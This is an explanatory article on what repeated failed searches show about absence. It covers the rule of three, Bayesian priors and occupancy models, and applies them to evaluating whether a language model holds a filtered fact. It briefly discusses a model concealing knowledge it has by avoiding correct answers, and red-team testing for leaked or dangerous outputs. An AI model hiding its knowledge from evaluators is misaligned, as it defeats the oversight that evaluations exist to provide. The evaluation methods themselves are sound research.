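# Inferring Absence from Repeated Failed Searches

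## What a search that finds nothing can show

Inferring absence from failed searches means judging how far a search that found nothing supports the claim that there was nothing to find. Ecologists face this problem when they survey a pond for a rare salamander and find none, and software testers face it when a program runs all night without crashing. Seeing one viper shows that vipers live at a site, but a visit without a sighting could mean either that the site has none or that the visitor missed them. Kery (2002), in *Inferring the absence of a species*, a study of three European snakes, concluded that an observer can confirm presence but can only infer absence with some degree of probability. *Was it there?* (2005), a review of statistical methods for wildlife surveys, states that surveys can never confirm that a species is absent.

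Repeated failures are still some evidence of absence, and we can partly calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose evaluators test a language model for a fact it should not know, perhaps because its developers tried to remove every document containing that fact from the training data. The evaluators ask 1,000 times, in various ways, and never get the fact. What can they conclude?

Researchers already infer absence from failed searches. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model, TypewriterLM, on text from no later than 1913 so that scholars could question it without getting answers shaped by hindsight. To check for later material in the models' training data, they asked TypewriterLM and several other "history" models one question about each of 1,744 historical events. A modern model graded the answers. The strict criterion required the right year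 and a correct detail not given in the question. The conversational version of Talkie-1930, the strongest of the group, passed on 34.5% of the 719 events from before its 1930 cutoff and on none of the 1,025 from after it. Luo and colleagues treat the score on later events as a measure of leakage, so a zero is evidence of a clean training set.

They add that the test is informative only for a model that can recall earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM, whose training text stops at 1875, scored zero on 1,350 later events, but also on 394 earlier ones. Because it fails such questions regardless of what its training data contained, its failures on the later events don't show whether the data included them.

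Talkie-1930 met the condition and could pass the same test on other events, but its 1,025 strict failures in a row were still misleading, because the model had knowledge it should not have had. *Introducing talkie*, by the model's makers Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), reports that the model learned some details of the Second World War and of the order that followed it, including the United Nations and the division of Germany. A looser criterion, under which an answer needed only some correct detail beyond the question, found signs of later knowledge in 0.9% of Talkie's answers, or about nine of them.

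### What it means for a model to know something

Before researchers can claim that a model doesn't know a fact, they need a definition of "know" that a search could provide evidence about. One workable definition is that a model knows a fact if some procedure in a stated class would make it produce the fact more reliably than guessing would.

"Some" is deliberately generous, and it suits the purpose better than "all" because someone worried about a fact getting out cares whether there is any way to elicit it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) call a fact *encoded* if a model answers correctly more than half the time on at least one of two tasks that recreate the fact's original Wikipedia context. They call it *known* only if the model meets the same threshold on all four of a set of ordinary questions, which cover two phrasings and both directions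 (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of those encoded facts without intermediate reasoning before the answer. An evaluator who asked only one of the failing questions would have reported that the model lacked a fact it had encoded.

The class of procedures needs limits, or every model would count as knowing everything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had filtered text about dual-use biology. These models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, but they could read the answer there, so their success doesn't show what they knew beforehand. Further training raises the same difficulty. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measure how much medical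 text a model needs before it catches up with one that saw such text from the start. A model that needs a great deal of text is plainly learning the material rather than recovering what it already knew.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as *latent* if prompting or steering the model's internal activity brings it out, and *absent* if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This distinction seems slightly wrong for knowledge that somebody has tried to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues also further trained models whose biological knowledge they had suppressed after the original training, using ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The suppression quickly wore off. This training cannot have taught the models much biology, so the knowledge must have already been there. The same training did not have this effect on the models with filtered data. A sensible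 class of search methods therefore includes further training on unrelated text and excludes anything that supplies the fact itself.

A search of a model's answers can miss information that is present in its internal activity. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, which is nearly the evaluators' situation repeated 1,700 times. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. Whether the model "knew" those answers depends on whether the stated class includes such readings. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses internal activity for a related reason, which is that a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacked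 the knowledge or had it and didn't reveal it.

Philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they stress that any test of this depends on the choice of queries and of what counts as success. A claim that a capability is absent depends on the same choices, so "the model does not know it" means that no procedure of this kind would elicit the knowledge.

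### Why a failure counts as evidence

An *attempt* is one try at finding the thing, such as one visit to a site or one sampled answer from a model. *Elicitation* is any procedure meant to make a model show knowledge or ability it has, such as prompting, repeated sampling or further training. The *detection probability*, written p, is the chance that one attempt succeeds if the thing is present. A *non-detection* is an attempt that finds nothing, whether or not the thing is present. The *prior probability of presence*, written ψ, is the probability that the thing is present, as judged before the search. The evaluators might estimate it from how often the developers' filter let other facts through.

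In this example, evaluators run one search on each of 1,000 models. Half of the models hold the fact, so the prior is 50%. The table compares searches of different power, assuming a model without the fact never produces it by luck.

| Chance that the search succeeds if the fact is there | Fact there, search finds it | Fact there, search misses it | Fact not there | Share of failed searches where the fact is there |
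|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 50 | 500 | 50 of 550 (9%) |
| 10% | 50 | 450 | 500 | 450 of 950 (47%) |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

When the powerful search fails, the probability of presence falls from 50% to 9%. It barely changes when the weak search fails, and it doesn't change at all when the search could never have succeeded, as in TimeCapsuleLLM's case.

The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of the observed result if the thing is present, divided by its probability if the thing is absent. A search for something absent is certain to fail, so the ratios for the three rows are 0.1, 0.9 and 1. Multiplying the odds before the search by this ratio gives the odds after it. With a ratio of 0.1, even odds become one to ten, or 50 against 500. In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey supposes that explorers would have had a 99% chance of finding unicorns by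 now if unicorns existed. Their failure to find any then has a probability of 1% if unicorns exist and 100% if they do not. Downey states the result as 100 to 1 against unicorns, which is a ratio of 1/100 under the definition above.

If a successful search would raise the probability, a failed one has to lower it. Econlib, an economics site, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's general argument for this. The probability before a search is an average of the two probabilities that might follow it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the first row, 45% of searches succeed and raise the probability to 100%, while 55% fail and lower it to 9%, so the weighted average is still the original 50%. The drop can be very small, and Yudkowsky's example is the gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that a missing one barely lowers the probability that a species existed.

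People sometimes treat a failed search as evidence that the thing they were looking for is there. During the Second World War, Earl Warren took the lack of sabotage in California as a sign that a Fifth Column, a hidden body of saboteurs, was waiting to act. Yudkowsky replies on Read the Sequences that saboteurs might wait, but that an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there are no saboteurs. Similarly, an evaluator who suspects a model of hiding what it knows has good reason to assume a lower probability of detection, and so to treat a failed search as weaker evidence of absence, but not as evidence of presence.

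The one exception is a test where guessing works. On four-option questions, a model without the knowledge should pick the right option about a quarter of the time. A model that almost never does may well be avoiding the right answer, because an ignorant model would be more likely to succeed than one concealing what it knows. The exception does not apply to facts that nobody could plausibly guess.

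### Rate, presence and unseen kinds

Failed searches can provide evidence on three questions, each with its own tool. It is easy to apply Talkie's zero out of 1,025 to the wrong question.

The most modest question is how often attempts of this kind succeed. After n failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on that rate, or about 0.3% for the evaluators. It requires no prior and no assumption about whether the fact is there. A success rate below this limit can still matter. A model that produces the fact once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of not producing it in 1,000 independent attempts, but would produce it around a hundred times in a million similar requests from users.

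Evaluators most want to know whether the model holds the fact at all. A count of failed searches can't settle that without the prior probability that the fact is present and the probability that a search would detect it if it were. Ecologists built occupancy models to estimate both from repeated visits to many sites, and the same formula uses them to calculate the probability that something is present after a run of non-detections. The detection probability is hard to estimate for a language model, because evaluators have to measure it on facts the model is known to hold and assume that the forbidden fact behaves like them. Talkie's 34.5% on earlier events is a rough measurement of this kind. It is probably too high for a forbidden fact, since one that slipped through a filter in a few stray documents may be far harder to recall than one that appears throughout the training data.

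Suppose instead that the evaluators collect leaked facts of any sort, rather than asking for one in particular. Some facts turn up repeatedly and others only once. The evaluators would then want to know about *unseen kinds*, the facts that have not yet appeared. Good–Turing estimates, which go back to the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, use the number of facts seen exactly once to estimate the missing mass, meaning the total probability of all the unseen kinds. This is the chance that the next item will be new. The estimate does not show whether a particular fact is among the unseen ones.

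### What independence adds

The conclusions so far about 1,000 failures depend on how the attempts relate to one another. Two attempts are *independent* if the result of one does not change the chances for the other. Tosses of a fair coin are the standard example. After nine tails, the coin still has an even chance of landing heads, so the chance of ten tails in a row is ten halves multiplied together, or 1 in 1,024.

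Suppose the detection probability is only 1% per attempt. If the fact is present and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 1,000 miss it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. This is also the likelihood ratio, and it would outweigh almost any prior. But if the attempts were all copies of each other, like a single coin toss written down 1,000 times, the likelihood ratio would be 0.99, and the evaluators would have learned almost nothing.

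Sampled answers from a language model lie somewhere between these extremes. Any flaw in a question's wording affects every answer to it, and this correlation can mean that 1,000 attempts provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

### Confidence and the probability of absence

Even when attempts are perfectly independent, readers may misinterpret the "95%" attached to the 0.3% limit. The limit is an *upper confidence bound*, calculated by a method that, in repeated use, gives a limit below the true rate no more than 5% of the time. The 95% describes how the method performs over many searches. If the true success rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one team in twenty would see 1,000 failures in a row. This calculation doesn't use a prior, so it can't give a probability of absence.

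Even careful researchers can confuse the chance of finding a species where it lives with the chance that a site is unoccupied. Kery calculated that a site of unknown status needs 12 visits without an asp viper before one can assume "with 95% probability that the site is unoccupied". The number comes from the detection probability in small viper populations, 0.23 per visit. If the visits are independent, the chance of missing the vipers on all 12 is 0.77^12, or about 4%. So 12 visits would find a viper about 96% of the time if vipers live at the site.

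The probability that a site has no vipers after a failed search depends partly on how common vipers are. If they live at 90 of every 100 such sites in a region, 12 visits to each site will find none at about 4 of those 90 and none at the 10 unoccupied sites. Vipers then live at about 4 of the 14 sites where none were found, so the probability that one of these sites is unoccupied is about 72%. If vipers live at only 10 of every 100 sites, the probability after 12 failed visits is above 99%.

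## The rule of three: bounding a success rate after no successes

The probability that a site has no vipers depends on how common vipers are, and evaluators seldom have a good estimate of how common leaked facts are. The rule of three doesn't require one, because it only puts an upper bound on the rate at which attempts succeed. That rate is the detection probability p if the model holds the forbidden fact, and zero if it lacks the fact and cannot guess it.

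### Deriving the limit

An attempt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent and share the same p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, 1,000 straight failures would be extraordinarily unlucky, but with p at 0.1% they would happen 37% of the time. The evaluators can therefore rule out a rate of 1% but not a rate of 0.1%. The 95% limit lies in between, where the chance of failing every time is exactly 5%:

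(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 failures, this is 0.299%. The shortcut comes from taking natural logarithms of the first equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. The evaluators can therefore rule out any rate at which they would have expected three or more successes.

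| Failures in a row (n) | Exact 95% limit | 3/n | Exact 99% limit | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.52% | 1.22% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.459% | 0.368% |

The shortcut always slightly overestimates the upper limit, but the error hardly matters by 300 failures. Raising the confidence level to 99% changes only the numerator, which becomes 4.6 because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which makes the numerator 3.7. Two teams with identical results can therefore publish "95%" upper limits that differ by almost a quarter. The one-sided version makes more sense here because a lower limit isn't useful when the rate may be zero.

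Engineers often use the same equation in reverse to decide how much testing a claim requires. A table in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* shows that a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 uses needs about 3,000 uses without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%.

### From surgery to software

The usual textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. With no successes, both the observed rate and its estimated standard error are zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events is small or zero*, recommend the exact calculation for clinical studies that record no serious harm, and note that such studies commonly give no interval.

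Doctors learned of the rule of three largely through *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, an article that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. One of its examples concerns a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) return to this case in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Even if the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

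By the 1990s surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and applied it to published series of appendix and gall bladder removals, none of which reported a major injury to a blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend keyhole surgery as the "method of choice" for appendix removal on the strength of a single such study.

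The rule has since spread well beyond surgery. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes closely related problems in drug surveillance and reliability engineering. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) builds on the same mathematics to calculate what AI safety benchmarks can establish.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, stress that the rule gives a worst case, so an upper limit of 12% doesn't mean that surgeons probably injure 12% of their patients. They propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which would be 0.04% for the evaluators. They also warn that the result becomes even more pessimistic when someone combines several such limits, for example by multiplying the limits for two safeguards that would both have to fail.

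A best estimate can mislead in the other direction. In one of their examples, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in a preventable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees no such death in 50 patients. Their formula gives a risk of 0.8%, which they take to suggest an improvement. But a hospital whose risk was still 1% would see the same result about 61% of the time, so it is very weak evidence that the changes helped.

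### Adding a prior

The 0.3% limit doesn't come with a probability that the true rate lies below it. A Bayesian calculation supplies one, but it needs a prior for the rate, meaning a view held before the search about which success rates are likely. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each possible rate then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts n failures, which is (1 − p)^n. Adding up the weight above any value x, as a share of the total, gives the probability that the rate exceeds x:

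(1 − x)^(n+1)

Setting this to 5% gives a limit of about 3/(n + 1). For 1,000 failures, the exact limit falls only from 0.2991% to 0.2988%. But anyone who accepts the prior can now say that the rate is below the limit with 95% probability.

The choice of prior is harder to justify. Several priors are supposed to express no opinion, but Winkler and colleagues object that these disagree sharply when there are no successes. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. It lowers the limit for the contrast agent from about 1.8% to 1.1%, and the evaluators' limit from about 0.30% to 0.19%. More extreme priors of the same family can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. After only ten failures, the upper limits from supposedly neutral priors range from almost zero to 24%.

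The uniform prior is also a strange choice for a rare event. It gives even odds that the new contrast agent would injure more than half of all patients, which no radiologist would believe. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. They assume that the new agent's expected risk equals the old agent's 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

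Most of that difference comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. Radiologists have a long record with the old agent to support this assumption, but evaluators may have no comparable record for a forbidden fact. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) defends the uniform prior against the usual alternatives. That prior seems a reasonable default when there is little outside evidence and the aim is to avoid understating the success rate.

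A high estimate isn't always the cautious one, though, because overestimating a test's false-positive rate understates the danger to someone who tests positive. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) discusses Smith's newborn daughter Casey, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13,000 for the false-positive rate, and at that rate Casey would have only a 1.7% chance of having the disorder. Using expert advice about the test, Winkler and colleagues instead expected one false positive in 14,000, which raises the chance to 5.3%, about three times as high.

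Evaluators could make the same mistake with an automatic grader. Suppose the grader has wrongly passed none of 1,000 incorrect answers, and then passes an answer that appears to contain the forbidden fact. If the evaluators assume that the grader errs 0.3% of the time because that is the upper limit, they will be too ready to dismiss a real leak as a grading error. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping the whole range of plausible rates, with their probabilities, until it is clear what decision the number will be used for.

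### Predicting further attempts

Once a developer releases a model, its users make many more attempts than the evaluators did. The uniform prior gives a simple formula for the chance that at least one of the next m attempts will succeed.

Imagine drawing a random number between 0 and 1 to represent the unknown success rate, and then another random number for each attempt. An attempt succeeds if its number is lower than the rate. If n attempts all fail, the rate must be the lowest of n + 1 random numbers, and the chance of that is 1/(n + 1). If a further m attempts also fail, the rate must be the lowest of n + m + 1 numbers, and the chance of that is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance of n + m failures by the chance of n failures gives the probability that the run of failures continues:

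(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is whatever remains:

m/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 failures, the chance of a success is about 0.1% on the next attempt, about 50% over the next 1,000 attempts, 91% over the next 10,000, and 99.9% over the next million.

*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the formula for a continuing run to Laplace and to De Morgan's work of 1838. Laplace notoriously applied the one-step version to the sunrise. Given 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, he put the odds that the sun would rise again the next day at 1,826,214 to one. The same reasoning gives only about an even chance that it will rise every day for the next 5,000 years.

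The sunrise example exposes a weakness in the uniform prior, which gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero and so implies that a success is certain if attempts continue long enough. According to *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023), Laplace recognized that his rule does not suit cases where background knowledge suggests there may be no exceptions. Priors that give absence some probability, as occupancy models do, imply a lower chance of eventual success.

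Among priors that assign no probability to absence, the choice matters mainly for short-run predictions. The Jeffreys prior gives a 29% chance of a success in the next 1,000 attempts, instead of 50%, but still gives a 97% chance of one in the next million.

The rule of three limits the average number of successes per 1,000 attempts, and any single run can exceed its average. Tuyl and colleagues therefore point out that it is an error to treat three as the most successes that a second run of 1,000 attempts is likely to produce. Under the uniform prior, the chances of zero, one, two and three successes in the second run are about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. These add up to 94%, slightly short of the required 95%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for such predictions.

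Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same even odds for software. If engineers begin with no relevant knowledge, a program that has run for some period without failing has a 50:50 chance of running equally long again without failing. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Short tests can support such a claim only if the engineers already have strong reasons to believe it.

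Language models have a similar gap between testing and use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The small fraction of those queries that seek a particular forbidden fact can still number a million. Under the uniform prior, evaluators would need to see about 19 million failures and no successes before the chance of any success in the next million attempts fell to 5%.

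Evaluators can do better by recording more than whether each attempt succeeded. Jones and colleagues automatically generated prompts asking for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the model's probabilities for its possible next words to calculate how likely each prompt was to produce specific harmful text. This can reveal a one-in-a-million chance without a million samples. The highest probability in a set of prompts rose in a regular pattern as the set grew, so they could extrapolate to larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method still requires the test prompts to be a fair sample of those that users will send.

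### Why the mix of attempts matters

A rate below the limit can still be above zero, so the rule cannot show that the fact is absent. The limit also applies only to the mix of attempts that the evaluators sampled. For example, a model might never state the fact in reply to a direct question, but state it 5% of the time when given the opening of a document to continue.

| Who makes the attempts | Direct questions | Documents to continue | Success rate |
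|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary users | 90% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Someone who has found the weakness | 0% | 100% | 5% |

The evaluators fail 1,000 times and correctly report an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate for direct questions. Ordinary users succeed more often than that, and someone who sends only documents succeeds at almost 17 times that rate. The evaluators would have seen the same results even if the model completed every document with the fact, so their results set no limit on the success rate for documents.

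Adding a few documents to the test would not help much. If ten of the 1,000 prompts were documents, the evaluators would still have a 60% chance of seeing no success. Ten failures would only bound the success rate on documents at 26%. Such differences between prompts are realistic, since Calderon and colleagues found models that failed ordinary questions about facts they could produce in the original context.

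*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a system that uses language models to turn ordinary English into a formal language for engineering designs. The system eventually produced output without conformance errors in all 604 test cases, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.5%. The paper claims this limit only for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and four models.

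Littlewood and Strigini likewise required software tests to be statistically representative of real use. They added that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) provides formulas that account for how often each kind of input occurs in use, if engineers know those frequencies. For language models, the frequencies are hard to know before release, and they can change quickly once somebody publishes a prompt that works.

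Even the value of n can be unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the challenge. A published "0%" without a count may not mean zero successes, since 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%.

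Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at each of 20 challenges. Counting attempts gives n = 600 and an upper limit of 0.5% on the success rate per attempt. Counting challenges gives n = 20 and an upper limit of 13.9% on the share of similar challenges that the model would solve within 30 attempts. The 0.5% limit assumes that all 600 attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, which is unlikely when every challenge accounts for 30 of them. If attempts tend to fail together, the true limit can be far above 3/n.

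## Detection probability and occupancy models

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the success rate of attempts, but a very low rate could mean either that the thing is hard to find or that it isn't there. Ecologists often have to decide which, for example when a developer wants to drain a pond where an endangered toad may still breed. They start from the same expression as the rule of three, the chance (1 − p)^n that n independent attempts all fail, and combine it with an estimate of how common the species is.

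### How many visits to one site

The rule of three takes the number of failures as given and solves for p. Ecologists usually have an estimate of p and want to know how many visits to make, so they solve for n. If they accept a 5% chance of missing a species that is there, the answer is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. A detection probability of 50% requires 5 visits, and one of 10% requires 29.

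Kery made 645 visits to 87 sites over five years and found that detection depended heavily on the size of the snake population. The chance of finding an asp viper on a single visit was 70% in large populations, 50% in medium ones and 23% in small ones. From large to small populations, the chance fell from 56% to 9% for the smooth snake and from 25% to 11% for the grass snake. Population size is unknown at a site where no snake has been found, so Kery cautiously used the figures for small populations. On that basis, inferring absence took 34 failed visits for the smooth snake, 26 for the grass snake and 12 for the viper. The published 9% for the smooth snake gives 32 visits, so Kery probably used an unrounded value closer to 8.6%. For large populations, the formula gives only three visits for the viper and four for the smooth snake.

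Pellet and Schmidt (2005), in *Monitoring distributions using call surveys*, applied the same formula to frogs and toads at 27 Swiss ponds, where they listened for 15 minutes from sundown. Tree frogs had a detection probability of 74% and required three visits, while natterjack toads, at 44%, required six. Detection probability also depends on conditions. Tree frogs called more on warm nights, and above 20°C a single visit would have been enough. Pellet and Schmidt also cite a study in which tiger salamanders had a detection probability of 27% in one year and 65% in another, which changes the required number of visits from 10 to 3.

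### The probability that the species is there

Pellet and Schmidt, like Kery, present their result as the number of visits needed to be 95% certain that a species is absent, although that many visits only give a 95% chance of finding a species that is present. In *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, Wintle, Walshe and colleagues call this confusion the inverse fallacy and cite Pellet and Schmidt's paper as an example.

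Wintle and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary species that a survey detects half the time when it is present. Six surveys in a row will miss it at an occupied site with probability 0.5^6, or 1.6%. Suppose past records show the species at one in four similar sites. Of 1,000 such sites, 250 have the species, and six surveys miss it at about 4 of them. The surveys also find nothing at the 750 sites without it, so the species is present at about 4 of the 754 sites with no detections, or 0.5%.

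If the species instead lives at three in four sites, the surveys miss it at about 12 of the 750 occupied sites and correctly find nothing at the other 250. The probability of presence after six failures is then about 4.5%, almost nine times as high, even though the surveys and their results are the same.

The general formula follows the same steps. A share ψ of the sites has the species, and n visits miss it at a share (1 − p)^n of those. The missed sites therefore make up ψ(1 − p)^n of all sites, while the sites without the species make up 1 − ψ. Dividing the missed sites by all the sites with no detections gives the probability of presence after n failures:

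ψ(1 − p)^n / (ψ(1 − p)^n + 1 − ψ)

In terms of odds, this is simpler. The odds of presence start at ψ/(1 − ψ), and every failure multiplies them by 1 − p. To bring the probability down to some target t, surveyors need

n = [log(t/(1 − t)) − log(ψ/(1 − ψ))] / log(1 − p)

failed visits, again rounded up. With a target of 5% and a prior of 50%, the top line is log(1/19), or −2.94. That is almost the same as log(0.05), which is −3.00. So the shorter formula gives roughly the right number of visits if the species is as likely to be there as not. For common species it gives too few, and for rare ones too many.

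The table applies both formulas to the snakes Kery studied. The last three columns show how many failed visits would bring the probability of presence to 5% or less.

| Snake | p in small populations | Kery's number of visits | Visits if 10% of such sites have the snake | Visits if 50% do | Visits if 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asp viper | 0.23 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Smooth snake | 0.09 | 34 | 8 | 32 | 55 |
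| Grass snake | 0.11 | 26 | 7 | 26 | 45 |

Wintle and colleagues point out that choosing a prior of 50% because it seems neutral can waste scarce survey time. In their example, a species occurs at 10% of sites and has a detection probability of 30% per visit. To be 99% sure that it is absent from a site, surveyors need 7 failed visits with a prior of 10%, and 13 with a prior of 50%.

A promising habitat raises the prior, so surveyors need more failed searches before they can conclude that a species is absent. Wintle and colleagues showed this with surveys of the cascade tree frog at 64 sites in eastern Australia. The frogs were most common along large streams with palms. A night-time search detected them 56% of the time and an automatic sound recorder 35% of the time. At the largest streams with palms, surveyors would need about 9 failed searches or 18 failed recordings to be 95% sure that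 the frogs were absent. The shorter formula gives only 4 searches or 7 recordings. The larger numbers correspond to a prior probability of about 99% that the frogs were present.

The target probability depends on the consequences of a mistake. Missing an endangered frog before construction begins could cause a local extinction, and missing an invasive pest could let it spread. Wintle and colleagues argue that choosing the target therefore requires social and political judgment, and that the consequences of being wrong must be weighed against the cost of more visits.

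### Estimating detection and occupancy together

These calculations need values for both p and ψ. Kery estimated p from sites already known to have snakes. Surveyors can estimate ψ from old records, but the estimate will be too low if earlier surveyors also missed the species. *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) showed how to estimate both from repeated visits to many sites, without knowing in advance which sites have the species.

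Surveyors write down a 1 for each visit that finds the species and a 0 for each that does not. A site with the record 01010 must have the species, so its three zeros are misses. The probability of this record is

ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

The record 00000 has two possible explanations. Either the species is there and all five visits missed it, or it is not there. The probability of this record is the sum of the two:

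ψ(1 − p)^5 + (1 − ψ)

Multiplying the probabilities of the records from all the sites gives the *likelihood*, the probability of all the results for given values of ψ and p. A computer then finds the values of ψ and p that maximize the likelihood.

Repeat visits can provide enough information to estimate both how often surveyors miss a species and how many sites it occupies. In a hypothetical survey, surveyors visit 100 sites twice. They find the species on both visits at 15 sites, on one visit at 30, and on neither at 55. If each visit to an occupied site has the same independent chance p of detecting the species, the chance of two detections is p² and the chance of exactly one is 2p(1 − p). Twice as many sites had one detection as had two, which gives a p of 50%. Both visits would then succeed at a quarter of occupied sites, so the 15 sites with two detections imply 60 occupied sites. The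 surveyors found the species at 45 sites, so they missed it at 15 of the 55 sites with no detections. The chance that the species lives at any one of those 55 sites is therefore 27%.

Estimating p from only the 45 sites where surveyors detected the species gives too high a figure, because it leaves out the occupied sites where they missed it on both visits. They detected it on 60 of the 90 visits to those 45 sites, which suggests a detection probability of 67% instead of 50%. Evaluators would likewise overestimate how easy leaked facts are to elicit if they looked only at the facts they had managed to elicit.

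MacKenzie and colleagues tested their method on volunteers' records from wetlands around Washington, D.C., and Baltimore in 2000. The volunteers went out after sundown and listened for frog and toad calls for three minutes per visit. They visited each of the 29 sites with usable records about nine times on average. They heard American toads at 10 sites (34%). The model estimated that toads lived at about 49% of sites, which implies that the volunteers missed them at about 4 of the other 19. That estimate had a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the number of missed sites is very uncertain. The volunteers heard spring peepers, a small frog, at 24 sites (83%), and the model's estimate was only slightly higher, at 85%.

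The method works badly when detection is rare. Suppose surveyors visit 100 sites three times each, looking for two species. A secretive species lives at 90 of the sites, but a visit detects it only 5% of the time. A conspicuous one lives at 15 sites, and a visit detects it half the time. The surveyors will probably find each species at about 13 sites. Yet a site where they didn't find the secretive species has an 89% chance of having it, compared with 2% for the conspicuous one.

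Only repeated detections at the same site distinguish these cases. The conspicuous species should appear more than once at seven or eight sites, and the secretive one at no more than about one. Tyre, Tenhumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Improving precision and reducing bias in biological surveys*, had this difficulty with some woodland birds in South Australia and could not rule out that the birds lived nearly everywhere. MacKenzie and colleagues found in simulations that the estimated share of occupied sites was sometimes nearly 100% when p was low. They advise caution about such estimates if p is below 15%, especially with fewer than seven visits per site.

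### More sites or more visits

Tyre and colleagues ran simulations to find out whether surveyors should spend extra effort on new sites or on repeat visits. They began with three visits to each of 100 sites, then doubled the effort by either adding 100 sites or making six visits to each original site. They compared how precisely each design estimated the effect of a habitat feature on the species' presence. Adding sites gave more precise results when a visit missed the species 40% of the time, but adding visits was better when the miss rate was 60%, with the changeover at roughly 50%. They recommended at least three visits per site for a usable estimate of p.

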